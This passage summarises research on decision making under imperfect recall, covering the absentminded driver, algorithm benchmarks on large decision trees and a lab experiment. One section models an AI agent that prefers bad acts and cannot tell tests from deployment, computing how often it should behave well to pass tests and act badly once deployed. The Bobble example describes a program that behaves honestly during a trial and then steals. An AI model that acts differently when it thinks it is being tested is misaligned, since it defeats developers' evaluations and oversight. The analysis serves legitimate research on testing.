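The value of recall is a ratio that should include only the gain from remembering what the agent once knew and forgot. In one of the paper's examples, an agent earns 2/3 with imperfect recall, 3/2 if she remembers everything she has learned, and 2 if she is also told the outcome of a chance event she never observed. Her value of recall is therefore (3/2)/(2/3) = 9/4, not 2/(2/3) = 3.

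A lone agent who follows her best plan can lose from forgetting only if the tree has absentmindedness or chance events. Otherwise, the ratio is exactly 1. For instance, an agent whose two picks must match can plan to pick the right-hand option both times, and she doesn't need to remember her first pick to do it.

Absentmindedness lowers the driver's expected payoff because he can get home only by chance. Even a driver who cares only about getting home succeeds at most one time in four, so perfect memory can multiply his payoff by at most 4. It actually multiplies it by 3, because the absentminded driver also gets some payoff when he ends up at the motel.

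The loss can grow quickly with the number of decisions. In another example, an agent named Lenny has to choose left for the first half of a series of rounds and right for the second half, but his memory resets after every round. He gets 1 if he succeeds and 0 otherwise. He would always succeed if he could remember earlier rounds, but without memory his best strategy is to toss a fair coin each time, which gives him an expected payoff of 1/16 over four rounds and 1/1,024 over ten.

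Remembering the outcome of a chance event can also be valuable. Suppose a machine picks one of ten symbols at random and Dory must name it twice, but she sees it only before her first answer and then forgets it. She wins one time in ten, whereas with perfect recall she would always win. The bound for chance events depends on how many ways they can branch. When a problem has both chance events and absentmindedness, multiplying the two bounds gives a bound for the whole problem.

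An agent's better memory can make everyone worse off when other people respond to it. Alice is deciding whether to use Bobble, an investment program that begins with a free trial. If Bobble can't tell whether the trial is over, any attempt to steal her money may well happen during the trial and make her quit, so it behaves honestly throughout and she trusts it. If Bobble remembers the trial, it will behave honestly until she invests real money and then steal it. Alice foresees this and doesn't use Bobble, so both lose the gains from investing.

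For a lone agent, recall can't make the best plan worse, because she can ignore what she remembers. But it can create new bad equilibria. In one example, an agent with imperfect recall has a single equilibrium, worth 1. Perfect recall splits one of her information sets and adds an equilibrium worth almost nothing, in which she avoids a good branch because she plans to choose badly there. Since she never reaches that branch, correcting only the bad choice would not raise her payoff as judged from the start. The paper removes such equilibria by requiring her choices to make sense even at information sets she would reach only by an unlikely error.

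### Algorithms on large problems

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (February 2026) tests how well computers find strategies in practice. It compares eight methods on 61 decision problems of three types, some with millions of nodes.

In the first type, a developer tests an AI agent in simulation before deploying it, and the agent can't tell a test from the real thing. In one example, the agent prefers to behave badly, earning 10 for a bad act in deployment and 1 for a good one. The developer tests it with probability 4/5, tests it again with the same probability if it passes, and never tests it more than twice. A bad act in any test ends the process with a payoff of 0. If the agent behaves well with probability g on every occasion, its expected payoff is

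(1/5 + 4g/25 + 16g²/25) × (10 − 9g).

The best value of g is about 0.55, which yields 2.43, compared with 2 for always behaving badly and 1 for always behaving well. So the tests make a badly motivated agent behave well more than half the time. But always behaving badly is also a CDT equilibrium because, by the causal calculation, one good act adds 1.6 through the chance that it occurs in a test and subtracts 1.8 through the chance that it occurs in deployment.

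The second type models privacy: an agent searches a network for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, and has to forget everyone it found unsuitable. On a grid, this resembles Battleship with a player who remembers hits but forgets misses. The third type consists of randomly generated trees.

One of the eight methods is Gurobi, a commercial program that looks for the best plan and can prove that a plan is the best. The other seven look for CDT equilibria. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the probabilities in the direction of the slope, and AMSGrad is a version that adapts its step sizes to past slopes. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. A variant, RM+, resets negative totals to zero. The "optimistic" and "predictive" versions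 use the last slope as a forecast of the next one.

| Method | Matched the best payoff found | Converged | Average rank for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 36.1% | 27.9% | 8.00 |
| Gradient descent | 44.3% | 72.1% | 5.08 |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 44.3% | 72.1% | 5.84 |
| AMSGrad | 60.7% | 98.4% | 3.35 |
| Regret matching | 70.5% | 83.6% | 2.80 |
| RM+ | 70.5% | 90.2% | 2.70 |
| Predictive regret matching | 73.8% | 78.7% | 4.24 |
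| Predictive RM+ | 70.5% | 80.3% | 3.99 |

Most runs had a four-hour limit. On a simulation problem with 540,000 nodes, the best strategy Gurobi found in that time was worth 6.41, while regret matching found one worth 8.54 in 19 seconds. Gurobi did better on some smaller problems. On a random tree with about 12,200 nodes, Gurobi took almost two hours to find a strategy worth 1.00, while regret matching stopped at 0.93 in under a second.

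The paper's main claim is that regret matching beats gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude. The table supports this for ordinary gradient descent, but AMSGrad performs closer to regret matching. AMSGrad converged more often than any other method, though sometimes to a worse strategy. On a search problem with 2.2 million nodes, it took 23 minutes to reach a payoff of 15.87, while RM+ took more than three hours to reach 16.36. The reported AMSGrad result for each problem is the best of 27 settings, whereas regret matching has no settings to tune.

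The paper adopts CDT for practical reasons. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, and Gurobi's results show that this matters beyond small problems. The usual way of applying regret matching to games, which has produced very strong poker programs, also fails under absentmindedness. It evaluates an information set by supposing that the player had tried to reach it, and it is unclear what this means if she may pass through the set several times. Under CDT, the quantity to calculate is the effect of changing one act, which is well defined and equals the slope of the planning value.

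Good results on these problems don't guarantee good results elsewhere. The paper constructs payoffs for which the gradient and regret-matching methods usually all fail. One example is 10(x²² − 0.1)², where x is the probability of one action. This payoff is 8.1 at x = 1 and 0.1 at x = 0, and it falls to 0 in between, at about x = 0.90. A search that starts below that point moves to x = 0 and stays there.

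### Two people in place of one driver

Unlike computers, people can't forget on command. Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argue that the standard methods of experimental economics cannot induce absentmindedness or control for it. They therefore tested Gilboa's model, which replaces the single driver with two agents who have the same payoffs. Two participants played these agents, so neither had to forget anything.

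When Huck and Müller repeatedly rematched the participants at random, they found strong support for the equilibrium that coincides with the driver's best plan. The rematching probably matters, because a fixed pair might learn to play the asymmetric equilibrium of Gilboa's game instead, with one always leaving and the other always continuing. People who keep meeting strangers have no way to agree on who should do which.

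Overall choice frequencies that match the equilibrium don't show that anyone randomised. With the usual payoffs, the same frequencies would arise if two-thirds of the participants always continued and one-third always left. A person paired at random with someone from this group would face the same odds as if everyone continued with probability 2/3, and would have no reason to change.

The experiment supports Gilboa's model as an account of how two people with a common aim behave, but it can't show whether the model describes a forgetful driver. Each participant faced another person's choice, which she could not control and had no special reason to expect to match her own, so it was natural for her to hold that choice fixed. The driver's other choice is his own, and he has to decide whether to hold it fixed too.

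The participants' behaviour also could not show what the driver ought to do. They may have approached the equilibrium by trial and error, without any view about rational choice. Even if they had all continued every time, the driver's best plan would still be to continue with probability 2/3.
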